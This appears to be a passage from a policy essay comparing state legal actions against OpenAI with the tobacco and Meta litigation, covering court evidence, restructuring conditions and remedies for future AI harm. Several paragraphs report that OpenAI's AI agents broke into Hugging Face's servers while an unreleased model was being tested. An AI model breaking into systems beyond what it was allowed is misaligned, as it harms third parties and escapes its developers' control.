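In April 2025 twelve former employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, offered the judge a brief supporting part of Musk's case. They said OpenAI's leaders had used the nonprofit's control over the business to recruit staff and win their trust. Such a brief can help a judge understand the stakes, but it is argument rather than testimony, and OpenAI's lawyers can't cross-examine it.

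In a deposition that October, Sutskever confirmed his criticisms of Altman but said that much of his material had come from Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer. His testimony was therefore better evidence of why he had wanted Altman out than of every incident he described. Florida quotes his remark about a pattern of lying without mentioning how much he relied on Murati.

At the trial in spring 2026, jurors heard McCauley describe a "toxic culture of lying" at OpenAI. They also heard Greg Brockman, the company's president, read from his diary. In 2017 he had written, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" In another entry, he wrote that he and his colleagues couldn't claim to be committed to the nonprofit. Like the tobacco companies' memos, the diary was harder to dismiss than testimony from a witness with a grudge. But it mainly revealed Brockman's motives and contained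 nothing about whether a particular model was safe.

Musk lost in May, when the jury found that he had sued too late and the judge accepted that finding. The case therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. His motives had also been easy to attack, because he owned a competing AI company.

The evidence was still useful to others. Florida filed its complaint less than three weeks after Altman testified, and quoted McCauley and Sutskever as well as Brockman's diary. Minnesota had similarly shared its tobacco documents with other states, though its lawyers had millions of pages to choose from.

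### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of Delaware and California got binding promises from OpenAI without a trial. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation based in California, and both attorneys general oversee charities, so they could have gone to court to block a restructuring that misused the nonprofit's assets.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed taking control of the business away from the nonprofit. The following April, Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at the company, organized an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. Other former employees signed it. In May OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control after all, and credited its discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

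Hedley and his colleagues may have strengthened the officials' position, but both attorneys general had started looking into the plan before the letter. The risk of losing funding probably mattered more. According to Florida's complaint, OpenAI was due to receive $40 billion from the investor SoftBank, half of it on the condition that OpenAI remove its limit on investors' profits by early 2026. A long court fight could have put about $20 billion at risk.

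Kathleen Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to oppose the restructuring in October 2025, on several conditions:

- The nonprofit appoints the directors of the new for-profit company and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee belonging to the nonprofit can require changes to a model or stop its release.
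- The committee's chair can't be a director of the for-profit company, but can observe its board meetings.
- OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before making major changes to how it is governed.

These terms go further than anything Congress has required of OpenAI, and the two officials obtained them in less than a year. But the terms depended on OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit. An attorney general couldn't use charity law in the same way against Google or Meta, which have never been nonprofits.

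The committee's authority over releases also could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. The committee could in principle have demanded safer testing, but only if it had known about the problem. An employee able to report directly to the committee or the attorneys general might have told them in time.

### Meta as a second tobacco case

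The state lawsuits against Meta over harm to children, a more recent test of the tobacco strategy, began with an insider. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied internal Facebook research and gave it to Congress, regulators and the press. According to one slide, Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. A group of attorneys general announced an investigation that November, about six weeks after Haugen testified to the Senate.

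In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in federal court, and several others filed their own cases. New Mexico sued that December. Its investigators had opened accounts posing as children and recorded the sexual material and messages that adults sent them. This gave the state direct evidence that didn't depend on Haugen or anyone else from the company.

Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later returned as a consultant, testified at New Mexico's trial in early 2026. He had worked on an internal survey of Instagram users, in which about 13 percent of those aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance in the previous week. He had sent his concerns to Mark Zuckerberg and other executives in 2021. His account connected a measured harm to people who could have reduced it, which most testimony about future AI disasters can't do.

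Court filings also described Project Mercury, a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project, and one employee compared keeping the results quiet to what tobacco companies had done. Meta said it stopped because the study's method was flawed. Participants might have reported feeling happier because they expected the break to help, but that is a reason to run a better study rather than drop the question.

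In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings that could increase the company's legal risk. She refused to let Meta keep those communications confidential. Judge Fitzpatrick had ruled the same way on many tobacco documents in Minnesota. Meta denied hiding research.

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer law and imposed $375 million in penalties, leaving a public nuisance claim for the judge to decide. A day later a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in a young woman's case and awarded her about $6 million. Brian Boland, a former Meta vice president, testified in the Los Angeles trial about the company's pursuit of growth. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts.

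New Mexico's verdict against Meta is encouraging for states that want to sue AI companies, because jurors could punish deception without calculating Instagram's cost to the state. But Meta can afford the $375 million, and the verdict came almost four and a half years after Haugen testified.

### How well does the tobacco comparison fit?

| | Tobacco | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury so far | Millions of smokers' illnesses | Sexual exploitation and mental-health problems among children | Deaths and other harms linked to chats; break-ins by agents |
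| State's own cost | About $100 million a year in Mississippi | New Mexico's jury awarded penalties instead | Florida claims "severe economic costs" but gives no figure |
| Concealed research | Withdrawn papers and privileged files | Project Mercury and the lawyers' advice | No similar study has come out |
| Legal duty | Mainly consumer law and repayment of state costs | Consumer law, including children's privacy | The same consumer laws; duties in model testing are largely untested |
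| States acting together | 46 in the final settlement | More than 40 sued, together or separately | Florida and California sued separately |

Florida's case is weakest on the cost to the state. The statistical comparison that states used for smokers' medical bills is harder to make for a chatbot. Florida cites a four-week MIT study in which people who chose to spend more time on ChatGPT were lonelier and saw other people less. The chatbot may have made them lonelier, but people who were already lonely may also have used it more. Florida would need to separate these effects before it could estimate what the chatbot cost the state.

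Florida has an advantage on personal choice, however. OpenAI may argue, as the cigarette companies did, that its users made their own choices. The people shot at Florida State University made no such choice, and neither did Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers.

OpenAI has also been more open about some dangers than the tobacco companies were. It said in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that the model might give advice on committing crimes. Florida cites this to show that OpenAI knew about the danger, but publishing it makes it harder to argue that the company hid it. The state's better argument is that advertisements aimed at families were more reassuring than the technical report, which few families would read. An insider who saw internal figures on how often ChatGPT gave teenagers dangerous advice could greatly strengthen that argument.

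California's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is closer to what AI safety researchers worry about. If a judge agrees that careless testing already breaks state law, an employee who objects to it would have more protection from dismissal.

### Can a state sue over a disaster that hasn't happened?

Courts usually award damages for injuries that have already happened or are likely enough to estimate. If a judge accepted Saunders's forecast of a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and put the damage at $1 trillion, the expected damage would be $100 billion. Charging the company that amount would be far too much if nothing happened. It would cover only a tenth of the damage if the catastrophe came, and nobody would be left to pay if it killed everyone.

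Another problem is who can sue. *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that OpenAI told a federal judge that a man's claims about potential future harm didn't amount to an injury, and that banning the company from Hawaii wouldn't fix the harms he alleged. An attorney general has broader powers than a private citizen to protect the public, but still needs more than an alarming prediction.

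Some states let people exposed to a toxic substance recover the cost of medical checks before they become ill. A state could try a similar claim for money it spent protecting its computers after an attack by AI agents. It could document that spending, though the amount would probably be small next to the medical bills Mississippi sued tobacco companies to recover.

An injunction suits future harm better because it is meant to prevent harm. The state would normally have to show that it was likely to win its case, that harm was likely without an order, and that money couldn't repair it. Admitted break-ins help show that harm is likely. It is harder to show that a break-in that injured nobody could lead to a disaster serious enough to justify stopping new models, which would also delay useful ones. A narrower order, such as requiring someone to watch dangerous tests at all hours, would be easier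 to justify with current evidence.

A deception claim depends on what the company said and what was true at the time, so no one has to estimate the chance of human extinction to decide it. In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control very advanced AI. Florida alleges in its complaint that the team received 1 or 2 percent. Company records could show whether that is right.

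But the broken promise also has to matter to the people the law protects. Florida must show that a statement was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their disadvantage, and probably few people chose ChatGPT because of that team's share of computers. Claims that the product is safe for teenagers fit consumer law much better. Promises about research might matter more to investors, in which case an insider should consider going to the Securities and Exchange Commission as well as a state attorney general.

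### Washington and the new attorneys general

In an executive order, President Trump told the US attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to the National Law Review. The order made exceptions for some subjects, including children's online safety. It can't cancel a state law by itself, and Florida is relying on general consumer and injury law rather than an AI statute, so the order seems a small threat to the parts of Florida's case about children.

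The request to stop new models is more vulnerable to challenge. OpenAI could argue that a judge in Highlands County, Florida, shouldn't control research in California that affects customers everywhere. Congress could also pass a law that blocks such cases. Whether ordinary fraud and negligence claims survived would depend on the wording of a bill like the Cruz–Klobuchar draft.

A larger group of states would have more bargaining power than Florida or California alone. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats gained attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in the November election. Many of the party's candidates had promised action on data centers and digital surveillance, but they may not sue over how companies test their models.

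Party differences needn't prevent a joint case. Florida's Uthmeier, a Republican, and California's Bonta, a Democrat, have both sued OpenAI, and attorneys general from both parties joined the tobacco and Meta cases. If Florida or California gets internal documents, it may be able to share them with the new attorneys general.
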